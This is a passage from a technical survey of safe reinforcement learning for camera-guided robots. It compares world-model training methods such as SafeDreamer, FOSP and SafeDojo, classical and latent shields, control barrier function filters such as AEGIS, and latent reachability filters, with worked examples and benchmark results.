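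The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short. Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts from recorded frames close to a decisive moment, especially one where the current policy fails, so that the model doesn't have to predict the whole approach. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task into stages and rolls out one stage at a time. On a real robot that packs a phone in four stages, success rose from 30 to 75 per cent. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) scores safety at a single randomly chosen step of each imagined rollout, partly because errors accumulate over longer ones.

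Short rollouts can end before the consequences of a dangerous action appear. If a car's speed leads to a collision 40 steps later, a 15-step rollout won't include the collision. The policy then depends on a critic to estimate the cost beyond the rollout, and cost critics tend to underestimate it.

### Why training finds the model's mistakes

Like a safety critic's underestimates, a world model's optimistic errors don't cancel out, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores best.

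Suppose a robot can reach across a table for a cup in 100 slightly different ways. In the 20 fastest, the arm brushes a vase. The model predicts the contact in 19 of those 20 and is right about the other 80, so it is 99 per cent accurate. The one fast route with no predicted contact has the best score, so after enough updates the robot takes that route and hits the vase nearly every time.

World models trained on robot data are likely to predict success where the robot would fail. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Happy Path* that successful demonstrations dominate the recordings, and that predictions break down when a misaligned grasp makes an object tilt or slip. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect by replaying the actions of four VLA policies inside world models and comparing the apparent success rates with those in the simulator. The baseline model often showed a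 completed task after a failed grasp. According to the line fitted to its results, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9 per cent of the time. Further training on the outcomes of different actions cut the average error in success rate from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

Shmueli and Shperberg work out exactly where the gap between imagined and real cost comes from. For a single robot, their result has the form

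$$J_c - \hat{J}_c \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \big(c_t - \hat{c}_t\big) + \big(\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(\hat{s}_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

Here $J_c$ is the real expected cost of an episode and $\hat{J}_c$ is the imagined one. The first bracket is the error in the predicted cost of the current step. The second compares $\hat{V}$, the model's estimate of the cost still to come, at the state the robot reaches and at the state the model predicts. The average is over the states the real robot visits. Suppose the model underestimates the cost of each step by 0.001 in a 100-step episode. It also places the gripper a little too far from a glass, which lowers its estimate of later cost by 0.002 per step. The real cost is then 0.3 higher than the imagined one, so a policy that just meets a budget of 0.2 in imagination has a real cost of 0.5.

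For this reason, Shmueli and Shperberg set the multiplier from the cost of real episodes, as Safe SLAC does. Collecting those episodes involves some real harm, and the correction doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet its cost limit. In the simulated battles, where cost was the number of units lost, their method met 5 of 12 nonzero limits, and no method met a limit of zero.

### SafeDreamer: planning and learning with a cost head

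DreamerV3 trains its policy on outcomes predicted by its world model, but it does not account for cost. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost head, a cost critic and a multiplier to DreamerV3, in three variants.

The first variant plans at every decision. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions, runs each through the world model and adds up the predicted reward and cost. From the sequences within the cost limit, it keeps those with the highest reward and samples new sequences near them. If too few are within the limit, it ranks all of them by lowest cost instead. After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action and planning begins again. The second variant plans the same way but also subtracts the critic's estimate of long-term cost when it ranks the safe sequences. The third trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts, so it makes decisions faster because it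 doesn't plan at run time.

Huang and colleagues tested the variants on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using 64-by-64-pixel images. The third variant earned about as much reward as the image-based method LAMBDA, with 94.3 per cent less safety cost. Planning did better on a task with moving obstacles, but training a policy did better at pushing a box, where the robot learned to wedge its head into a gap in the box. The planners rarely found this technique.

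Huang and colleagues aimed for near-zero cost but set the cost limit on the image tasks to 2.0, because a learned cost head returns a small positive number even when the robot is perfectly safe. The planner multiplies the average predicted cost per step by the length of the episode, so with a limit of zero, any positive output would rule out every plan. For 1,000 steps, a limit of 2.0 allows an average of 0.002 per step, and a head that gave 0.003 in an empty room would still rule out every plan. Cost did not fall when they removed the part of training that makes the model reconstruct the image, which suggests that the latent state then no longer represented the hazards.

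### FOSP: starting from recorded data

SafeDreamer learns by acting, so its early mistakes happen in the environment. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of world model but trains the policy on a fixed set of recordings before letting it act. For the simulated tasks, these recordings were 200 attempts each from a safe policy, an unsafe one and a random one. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a method for driving, also trains its world model from recordings.

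During the second stage, Cao and colleagues freeze the policy trained on recordings and train a new one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the program picks one at random, with better odds for the action with the higher estimated reward relative to its estimated cost. The old policy can therefore act where the new one is still poor. A separate network estimates the probability of a future violation, and training favours reward when that probability is low and returning to safety when it is high.

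On five image-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, FOSP ended with an average cost of 0.54 and an average reward of about 16. SafeDreamer, given the same recordings and further practice, ended with a cost of 1.01 and a reward of 12.5. DreamerV3 had a reward of 20.8 and a cost of 171.1.

Unexpectedly, training on mostly safe recordings produced a reckless policy, and training on mostly unsafe ones produced an overcautious policy. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the world model, which predicts cost badly when one kind of experience dominates, so a model trained on few collisions rarely predicts one.

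They also tested the method on a real Franka arm, a common research robot, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The policy received images from a fixed camera and the position of the gripper, and people labelled the collisions by hand. On three tasks with unfamiliar obstacles, the arm hit something in 50 to 60 per cent of 20 tests before fine-tuning and in 20 to 30 per cent afterwards. The success rate rose from 20–40 per cent to 50–65 per cent. The arm still hit something in 40 to 45 per cent of tests during fine-tuning, so learning from recordings first did not make learning on the arm safe.

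### SafeDojo: a video model for a pretrained policy

SafeDreamer and FOSP train small models on a narrow set of tasks. SafeDojo, released in June 2026, applies the idea to a VLA with 7 billion parameters. Its world model is Wan 2.2, a large pretrained video generator, fine-tuned to take robot actions as input. The model predicts the next eight frames from recent frames and the next eight actions, and the policy chooses its following eight actions from those predicted frames. To make the model more robust to errors in its own output, the team sometimes froze the input frames during training.

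Two separate networks score each rollout. The success head is an image classifier that estimates from each predicted frame whether the task is complete. The contact head uses the current latent state and the eight proposed actions to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each step, before the video model generates the frames for those steps.

SafeDojo averages the $M$ highest contact probabilities in a rollout, with $M = 16$, because averaging over the whole rollout would hide a short collision. If an arm touches an obstacle for 16 of 240 steps, with a predicted probability of 0.9 during contact and 0.02 otherwise, the average over the $M$ highest values is 0.9, while the average over all steps is 0.08. This *top-M* cost replaces measured cost in the usual multiplier rule, with a budget of $d = 0.2$ and a learning rate of 0.05. An average top-M cost of 0.5 over 16 rollouts from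 the same starting point raises the multiplier by 0.015.

The program then compares the 16 rollouts with one another using a method called GRPO. It converts each reward and cost into a score, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. It then subtracts the multiplier times the cost score from the reward score and makes actions with a positive result more likely.

With these settings, training lasts only 20 to 100 policy updates, which leaves the multiplier little time to adjust, so its starting value matters a great deal. On one task, starting at 0.1 gave 38 per cent safe success, 0.2 gave 58 per cent and 0.6 gave 26 per cent, and the team chose 0.2. At that value, training makes a rollout with a reward one standard deviation above average more likely unless its cost is more than five standard deviations above average, which is impossible in a group of 16. The contact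 penalty therefore mainly affects the choice between rollouts with similar rewards, unless the multiplier rises well above its starting value.

The danger data came entirely from simulation. For each of four groups of tasks, the team trained the video model and the contact head on 1,500 recorded attempts, 750 with a collision and 750 without. Training the policy then added no collisions. One SafeVLA policy, by comparison, accumulated 4,282 collisions, 5.7 times the 750 in each group's recordings.

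### What SafeDojo achieved

SafeLIBERO adds obstacles to LIBERO's tabletop tasks. Level I places them near the object the robot must pick up, and Level II places them further away, along the arm's path. All methods trained on Level I only. *Safe success* is the share of attempts that complete the task without touching an obstacle. The comparison also included AEGIS, a filter that corrects actions at run time. The other methods scored as follows, in per cent. The collision-free column averages the published figures for the 16 tasks.

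| Method | Task success, Level I | Collision-free, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Safe success, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (OpenVLA-OFT) | 52.12 | 63.88 | 39.00 | 43.38 |
| PPO, reward only | 54.12 | 61.38 | 39.88 | 43.25 |
| SafeVLA | 54.25 | 71.25 | 45.00 | 49.50 |
| WMPO, video model, reward only | 60.62 | 64.38 | 44.88 | 46.12 |
| WoVR, video model, reward only | 50.62 | 59.50 | 37.62 | 44.00 |
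| SafeDojo | 64.50 | 72.75 | 53.25 | 49.62 |

On Level I, SafeDojo beat SafeVLA by 8.25 points, mostly by finishing more tasks, since the two avoided collisions about equally often. It was far ahead on two groups of tasks and one point behind SafeVLA on a third. On the long tasks, where rollouts can last 512 steps, it matched plain imitation at 34 per cent. Compounding error would produce this pattern, though long tasks are hard for other reasons too.

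On Level II the lead is only 49.62 per cent to 49.50. The scores for single tasks are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 attempts per task and 800 per level, so the difference would be a single attempt. SafeVLA avoided collisions slightly more often on this level, in about 76 per cent of attempts on average against 74. Learning from imagined danger therefore transferred to new obstacle positions about as well as learning from simulated danger, with far fewer collisions during training.

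The results on real Franka arms are stronger. The team set five tasks, each with a box in the way: putting a bowl on a plate, picking out an apple, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks, and stacking blocks with two arms. For each task it added 50 collision-free demonstrations and no unsafe robot data. SafeDojo's average safe success was 70 per cent, against 36 for SafeVLA, 22 for WoVR and 10 for imitation alone. WoVR, which trains its policy in a video model without a contact signal, completed 66 per cent of its attempts but touched the box in most of them. Each method had only ten attempts per task, but over all 50, the gap between SafeDojo's 35 safe successes and SafeVLA's 18 is too large to be explained by chance in the trials alone. The only obstacle tested was a box.

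### How much the predicted future contributes

The team tested which parts mattered on a single Level I task. Removing the contact head lowered safe success from 48 to 38 per cent. Holding the multiplier constant lowered it only to 46 per cent, a difference of one attempt in 50.

They also varied the inputs to the scoring networks. The standard version uses the current latent state and the proposed actions. Adding the predicted states for the next eight steps raised safe success from 48 to 50 per cent, but task success fell from 60 to 58 per cent and attempts took longer. Predicted states alone gave 36 per cent. The added predictions helped little, possibly because their errors offset the information they provided. The current scene and the planned movement already contain most of what determines whether an arm will hit a visible box in the next eight steps. The video model is mainly useful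 for producing the later scenes from which the contact head can judge the next movement.

Staying within the budget in imagination was a weak test of safety. At the end of training on that task, the average top-M cost was 0.101, about half the budget. *SafeDojo* states that this does not establish that the deployed policy meets the original cost constraint. The policy whose published scores match those of the selected policy hit an obstacle in 28 per cent of test attempts.

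Part of the discrepancy comes from the cost measure. If the predicted probability of contact is 0.9 at three steps of a rollout and 0.02 at the rest, the average over the 16 highest steps is about 0.19, which is within the budget, but a single step of contact makes an attempt unsafe in the test. The contact head's errors also contribute. Given one step with contact and one without, it ranks them correctly 91 to 97 per cent of the time, but training steers the policy toward the cases it gets wrong. SafeDojo also updates its multiplier from predicted contact alone, so policy training does not account for collisions that the head misses. Setting the multiplier from measured collisions, as Shmueli and Shperberg recommend, would be easy in the SafeLIBERO simulator, but on a physical arm it would cause some of the collisions that training in imagination avoids.

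## Why are shields hard to build for image inputs?

Cost limits and imagined collisions change a policy only during training, while a shield can still override a dangerous action once the robot is running. The original shield design is proven to prevent all forbidden events, but the proof assumes that the shield knows the exact state, which a camera doesn't supply.

### The classical shield

A classical shield is built from a safety rule and a finite model of the world. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives the example of a car that must never collide and must stop whenever the light is red. The model, called an *abstraction*, contains only what matters for the rule. It lists the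 possible states, the actions available in each, and the states each action can lead to. A program combines the rule and the model into a game in which the robot picks actions and the environment picks among their possible outcomes. The program then computes the states from which the robot can follow the rule forever.

For example, the state of a car approaching a wall is the number of free cells ahead and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step, the car raises its speed by 1, keeps it or lowers it by 1, and then moves forward at the new speed. The program first marks every state in which all actions make the car hit the wall. With no free cells and a speed of 2, for instance, the car hits the wall even if it brakes to 1. The program then marks every state in which all actions lead either to the wall or to a marked state. This round marks the state with two free cells and a speed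 of 3, because the car can at best brake to 2, which leaves it with no free cells and a speed of 2. The program repeats this step until a round marks no new states.

The marked states form the *unsafe set*, from which no action can prevent harm. For every other state, the program stores the actions that keep the car out of that set. With three free cells and a speed of 2, the car may brake or keep its speed but not accelerate. At run time, the shield looks up the current state and either restricts the policy to the stored actions or replaces a forbidden one. The car then never hits the wall, however bad its policy is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced this method, and its shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in every test scenario. According to the paper, the main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions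 are unsafe.

The lookup also needs the current state. If the shield counts three free cells when there are only two, it lets a car moving at speed 2 keep that speed, and the car then cannot stop before the wall. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a car one cell further from the wall.

### The size of the table

If a program divides each variable into 100 cells, three variables, such as a position on a plane and a heading, make a million states. Six variables make a trillion, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. The angles and speeds of a Franka arm's seven joints are 14 variables, which make 10²⁸ states without counting any objects on the table. Coarser cells reduce the number of states but make the shield more restrictive, since it has to treat a whole cell as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe.

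Using the image as the state is infeasible because there are too many possible images. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per colour channel, can take 256 to the power of 12,288 values, a number with more than 29,000 digits.

A shield can avoid the full table by searching forward only from the current state. *Bounded prescience shielding*, a 2021 method for video games, runs the game's own program a few steps ahead and rejects actions that lead to a violation. It can miss a violation that is already unavoidable but lies beyond the last step searched. It also needs a copy of the environment's program at run time, which isn't available for physical settings such as a kitchen.

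### Sampling futures from a world model

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced *latent shielding*, which replaces the game's program with a learned world model and adds a network that labels each latent state safe or unsafe. The shield samples several imagined futures that begin with the policy's proposed action and continue with actions the policy chooses. If too many of these futures contain an unsafe state, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none does, the agent acts at random.

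They tested it on a grid world, where an agent sees 64-by-64-pixel images and has to reach targets while staying off red squares. The shield looked two steps ahead and sampled 20 futures per decision. On a fixed grid, the trained agent averaged 0.30 violations per test episode, against 2.25 for the same agent without a shield. On grids that changed between episodes, the averages were 4.50 with the shield and 33.7 without it. Bounded prescience shielding, which had access to the real program, had no violations on either kind of grid, though its agents earned less reward.

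Latent shielding improved safety much less during training. On the changing grids, the shielded agent committed 14,018 violations while learning, only 8 per cent fewer than the unshielded one. It had to enter red squares to learn that they were unsafe. He and colleagues also kept the shield off at first, because an untrained labelling network might label every state unsafe, and the shield would then block the exploration that could correct it.

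Twenty samples also give a rough estimate of risk. Let $p$ be the true probability that a violation follows and $\hat p$ the share of $m$ sampled futures that contain one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

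samples are enough to estimate the risk within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, derive this bound for their shield. For an error of at most 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, $m$ must be at least 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 futures for every decision. Twenty futures guarantee only an error below about 0.30. An action that causes harm 5 per cent of the time would produce 20 harmless futures in a row 36 per cent of the time.

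The bound is conservative when risks are small. If none of 300 sampled futures contains a violation, we can conclude only that the risk is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A compact latent model can produce hundreds of futures at once, but *SafeDojo*'s 14-billion-parameter video model could hardly do so for every decision of a moving arm.

The learned model's error adds to the sampling error, because the sampling bound assumes that the samples follow the true dynamics. Suppose that at each step the model gives every event a probability within 0.01 of the true one. Over 15 steps these errors can add up to 0.15, and more samples don't reduce them. With the sampling error of 0.05 from 738 futures, the estimated risk could be wrong by 0.20. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) extend the sampling bound to learned models, but only for systems whose full state is observable. With a camera,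 the latent state would first have to contain everything that matters for safety.

Goodall and Belardinelli's *approximate model-based shielding* makes two changes to latent shielding. It adds a safety critic to estimate the harm beyond the last imagined step. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a robot into acid. Looking two steps ahead from the start of the belt reveals no danger, but a critic can learn that being on the belt leads to harm. The other change is a backup policy, trained only to reduce harm, that takes over when the estimated risk is too high. An override therefore protects the robot only if the backup policy has learned to avoid harm.

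On a small set of Atari games, the 2023 version greatly reduced the rate of violations. The 2024 version did the same on image-based Safety Gym tasks, compared with other safe learning algorithms, but only after a correction. At first, the task policy kept steering towards a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, and the robot got stuck. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the unstable results to this conflict. They solved it by penalising the task policy for predicted harm, which made training more stable.

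### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* (CBF) replaces the table with a formula. It is a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a gripper near an obstacle, $h$ can simply be the distance between them. The safety condition limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. With $\alpha(h)=10h$ and distances in metres, a gripper 10 centimetres from a glass may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At 1 centimetre the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and at contact it is zero. Because the speed limit falls in proportion to the gap, the gap never closes.

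The filter then looks for the permitted action nearest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

For most robots, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command $u$, so this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly. Suppose the gripper is 1 centimetre from a glass directly ahead, and the policy proposes moving forward at 0.2 metres per second and left at 0.1. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.1 and keeps the sideways speed the same. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the filter returns it unchanged.

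The number of variables hardly matters, because the filter evaluates a formula at a single state. But it does need that state and an $h$ that suits the machine. Distance works as $h$ for an arm that can stop almost at once, but not for a car. The rule above lets a car 1 metre from a wall approach it at 10 metres per second, but the car would then have to brake at 100 metres per second squared to keep following the rule. Cars can brake at about 7, so their $h$ has to include the stopping distance.

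### AEGIS and the second test

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a CBF filter for vision-language-action models and called it AEGIS. It computes a distance from camera images in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, names the one object most likely to be in the way, for example a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
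3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the box into a cloud of points in space. The program drops the 20 per cent of points furthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the points and puts another around the gripper. The distance between the two ellipsoids is $h$.

Their theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system identified the right object, the point cloud is complete, and each ellipsoid encloses what it represents. Most of the proof's assumptions are therefore about perception. Dropping the cloud's outer points removes stray measurements but can also cut off a spout or a handle. A command of size 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 metres per second, so with $\alpha(h)=10h$ the filter starts to slow it only 2 centimetres from the ellipsoid. If a handle sticks out further than that,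 the gripper can strike it at full speed. The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the arm, which can hit things even when the gripper does not.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, which they created, with the VLA π0.5 as the base policy. Adding the filter raised the share of collision-free attempts from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent and, more surprisingly, task success from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked the target. The researchers trace the remaining collisions to misidentified objects, errors in locating them, trimmed point clouds and contact by other parts of the arm.

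*SafeDojo* retested the same filter on a different VLA and got a worse result. Adding the filter lowered average safe success from 39.00 to 28.50 per cent on Level I and from 43.38 to 30.50 per cent on Level II. The table compares the two tests, with figures in per cent. The collision-free figures for *SafeDojo* are averages over its 16 tasks.

| Test | Base policy | Collision-free, alone | Collision-free, with filter | Task success, alone | Task success, with filter |
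|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, both levels | π0.5 | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| *SafeDojo*, Level I | OpenVLA-OFT | 63.9 | 81.5 | 52.1 | 32.4 |
| *SafeDojo*, Level II | OpenVLA-OFT | 70.6 | 88.5 | 52.1 | 33.1 |

The filter reduced collisions in both tests. In the retest it also stopped the arm from finishing many of its tasks. With the filter, 88 per cent of successful attempts on Level I were free of collisions, against 75 per cent without it, but far fewer attempts succeeded.

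Much of the difference probably comes from the base policies. In the first test, π0.5 hit something in more than 80% of attempts, so preventing collisions also turned many failed tasks into successes. *SafeDojo* had already fine-tuned its policy on collision-free demonstrations of the SafeLIBERO tasks. That policy avoided the obstacle in nearly two-thirds of attempts without the filter, which left fewer failures for the filter to prevent.

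The filter can still sharply reduce task success when the robot rarely collides without it. In one long task, where the robot puts two mugs on two plates, it avoided collisions in 90 per cent of attempts and succeeded in 62 per cent without the filter. With the filter, it avoided collisions in 98 per cent and succeeded in 4 per cent. Hu and colleagues describe a mechanism that could explain this, in which the filter pushes the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusual heights, where the policy behaves erratically and often fails to recover.

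The filter's shape may add to the problem. The ellipsoid around the gripper measures about 12 by 24 by 22 centimetres, and Level I obstacles stand close to the object the robot has to pick up, so the filter could block a grasp that the real gripper has room to make. The shape can't be the only cause, because π0.5 completed most Level I and II tasks with an ellipsoid of that size.

Different time limits explain some of the gap. On two of the four long Level I tasks, every filtered attempt failed and ended at 500 steps, while other methods ran for longer. Without the long tasks, average safe success on Level I is 40.7 per cent for the policy alone and 34.3 per cent with the filter, so the loss is smaller but remains. On *SafeDojo*'s real arms, the filtered policy completed 8 of 50 attempts safely, against 5 for the policy alone. Nobody has yet run the same filter on both base policies under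 the same time limit, which would show how much the choice of policy matters.

### Distilling a filter into a network

AEGIS needs depth measurements and calibrated cameras in addition to the policy's own images. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used exact positions only during training to build a safety filter for a small wheeled robot that drives among obstacles and a walking person. They rebuilt each test location as a photorealistic simulation, where a CBF filter with access to the true positions, called the *teacher*, corrected the commands of several navigation policies. They trained a network, the *student*, to reproduce the corrected command from three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed command. Only the student runs on the real robot, and it takes 9.2 milliseconds per decision.

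The teacher must not react to things the camera cannot show. Suppose it brakes whenever a person stands behind a pillar, and half the pillars in the training data hide somebody. The student then gets the same images labelled with two different actions. Training it to minimise squared error teaches it the average, a partial braking that suits neither case. Yoo and colleagues let the teacher respond to a person only if that person appeared in at least one of the student's three frames. The teacher also estimates the person's speed from the last sighting and adds a safety margin, because people may change pace after leaving the picture. In simulation, removing the margin raised the share of runs in which the student hit a person from 10.8 to 15.3 per cent.

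In 900 simulated runs per method, the navigation policies alone avoided collisions 53.0 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent with the teacher and 86.1 per cent with the student. In most cases, the student did better than two earlier CBF filters that need a three-dimensional map of the scene, even though those filters had the person's exact position. The earlier filters' formulas were designed for static scenes and ignore a person's speed.

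Yoo and colleagues also ran 180 trials with a real robot, half of them with the filter. The robot hit something in 51 of 90 runs without the filter and 19 of 90 with it (counts calculated from the published percentages). Collisions with people fell from 29 to 10. This is a large improvement, but a robot that hits someone in one run out of nine is far from safe. The CBF theorem doesn't apply to the student, which only approximates the teacher's outputs. The team also trained a separate student for each location, so a new building needs a new simulation and more training. They leave a filter that works in unfamiliar places to future work.

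### Planning around the camera's error

AEGIS treats its estimated distance as correct. A more careful controller would allow for error in that estimate by staying safe in every state consistent with the image. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this in three stages.

One approach first reduces each image to a short list of numbers. A large pretrained vision network extracts features, and a small network compresses them into numbers that are close to a linear function $Cx$ of the robot's state $x$. Training also favors numbers from which the state is easy to recover over a few time steps.

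The second stage measures how far the reduced image is from $Cx$ at many known states and fits a smooth curve $b(x)$ above the errors:

$$\big|\,p(\text{image}) - Cx\,\big| \le b(x).$$

The bound depends on where the robot is, and is larger in places where something blocks the view.

In the last stage, a program plans a path and a feedback rule together. For every time step it computes a *tube*, the range of states the robot could be in given the worst allowed errors, and it keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. Suppose a robot drifts by up to 2 centimetres per step and its camera measures its position to within 5 centimetres. If it corrects the full measured deviation at each step, it stays within 7 centimetres of its path. After 10 steps where the camera is useless, it could be up to 27 centimetres off, so it could no longer safely pass through a gap with 20 centimetres to spare on each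 side. Since the planner tries to keep the tube narrow, it may choose a longer route with a better view.

Leeman and colleagues tested this on three simulated systems, with 750 runs for each method. They compared it with a controller that plans as if its observations were perfect and with one that seeks good views but leaves no safety margin. The table shows the percentage of runs that violated a constraint.

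| System | Input | VISION-SLS | Assumes perfect observations | No safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 state variables | Overhead camera | 1.6 | 6.53 | 55.87 |
| Quadrotor, 10 variables | Onboard camera | 0 | 0 | 92.8 |
| Humanoid, 59 variables | Joint angles and body pose, no camera | 0 | 0 | 98 |

The car test is the best evidence for VISION-SLS. The car had to cross a car park whose middle was hidden from the overhead camera, and the planner steered around the hidden area. Leeman and colleagues also tried a barrier-function controller that used a neural network to estimate the distance to obstacles and made no allowance for the network's errors. It violated constraints in 27.93 per cent of runs, though they attribute this partly to the difficulty of finding safe actions for a car. On the quadrotor and the humanoid, the controller that assumes perfect observations was just as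 safe as VISION-SLS. The humanoid performed a backflip without using images, so its test shows that the planning scales to many variables but doesn't test vision.

A real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, drove through an office three times using its onboard camera and stayed within its tubes each time. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 63 per cent.

The guarantee holds if the equations of motion are accurate to within a known error and $b(x)$ exceeds the camera error wherever the robot might go. Leeman and colleagues checked the second condition at 500 random states in the car park. A curve fitted to 50 measurements covered the error in 91.4 per cent of the states. One fitted to 500 measurements covered 99 per cent, and using 1,500 brought no further gain. If the error at each step independently had a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, it would do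 so at least once in 26 per cent of 30-step plans. Most of these excesses would be harmless, because the tube allows for the worst errors at every step at once, but the guarantee would no longer cover those runs. This may be why the car still violated a constraint in 1.6 per cent of runs. The bound is most reliable near the conditions in which the team measured it, so a new environment needs new measurements.

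The method uses the camera to locate the robot, but the planner receives the obstacles' positions in advance. Planning the car's 4.5-second path took 3.6 seconds. Neither the plan nor the guarantee would cover a pedestrian who stepped out after that.

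## Can a safety filter work on learned image features?

AEGIS measures a distance from camera images, and VISION-SLS receives the obstacles' positions in advance. Both suit dangers that an engineer can describe with positions, but nobody has a formula for how close an open bag is to spilling. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a method from control theory, computes which states make a failure unavoidable. It needs a way to recognise the failure once it has happened and a rule for how the state changes. Since 2025, researchers have applied it to the latent state of a world model, which supplies that rule.

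### From the failure set to the unsafe set

The car from the shield example also shows how HJ reachability works. It can change its speed by one at each step before it moves. At a speed of 3, it needs 3 cells to stop even if it brakes as hard as it can, so with only 2 free cells before the wall it is certain to crash, although it hasn't touched anything yet.

That state is in the unsafe set but not in the *failure set*, which contains only states where harm has occurred, here those with a negative gap. A classical shield finds the unsafe set by marking states round by round, whereas HJ reachability gives every state a number.

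The method begins with a *margin function* $l(s)$, which is negative in the failure set and positive outside it. For the car, the gap itself will do. The *value* $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the car will ever have from state $s$ onwards if it always takes the best action. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state is the smallest margin from now on, which is the lower of the current margin and the smallest margin after the best next action. For example, a car with a gap of 2 and a speed of 3 has a current margin of 2. Braking takes it to a gap of 0 at a speed of 2, and braking again takes it to a gap of −1. The value is therefore min(2, −1) = −1. States with negative values make up the unsafe set.

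| Gap | Speed | Margin now | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Safe |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Safe, stops at the wall |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | Unsafe, no harm yet |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Safe |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Failed |

The equation also gives the best evasive action in each state, the one that leads to the highest value. A filter can use the value as its monitor and this action as its fallback.

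A program can't reliably solve the equation by starting from a guess and updating it, because the equation has many solutions. A guess of −100 for every state satisfies it, since −100 is lower than any margin. Solvers therefore use a discounted form:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, there is only one solution, and every update brings the guess closer to it. But distant dangers count for less. With $\gamma = 0.7$, a gap of 0 at a speed of 2 has a value of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7. A gap of 2 at a speed of 3 has a value of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−0.7) = 0.11, so a state from which a crash is certain looks safe. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second value is −0.61, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. Researchers choose a $\gamma$ close to 1, such as 0.995, and often treat small positive values as unsafe too.

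A table of values is enough for this car, but not for a latent state of hundreds of numbers. Reinforcement learning replaces the table with a safety critic, a network that estimates the value after a given action. The training program collects steps, each with a state, an action, a margin and the next state. It computes the right-hand side of the discounted equation using the critic's current estimates and adjusts the critic towards the result. A second network, the *safety policy*, learns to choose the action that the critic rates highest. This critic learns the worst single moment, unlike the critic for a cost limit, which learns a sum of future harm. The procedure doesn't need equations of motion, only examples of what follows from an action, which a world model can provide.

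### Running the calculation in imagination

Nakamura and colleagues call the result a latent safety filter. They build it in three stages:

1. They train a world model on recordings and then keep it fixed.
2. They label the recorded images as failed or not failed, and train a small classifier to give a positive number for the latent state of a safe image and a negative number for that of a failed one. The classifier is the margin function.
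3. They train the critic and the safety policy in imagination. Each rollout starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary latent vector might not correspond to any real scene. In the simulated car test, rollouts last 25 steps.

At run time, the filter encodes the camera images and predicts the next latent state $\hat z'$ under the action that the task policy proposes:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(\hat z') > \epsilon, \\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

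In theory the threshold $\epsilon$ can be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in a simulated block-lifting task and 0.3 on a real arm to allow for errors and delays.

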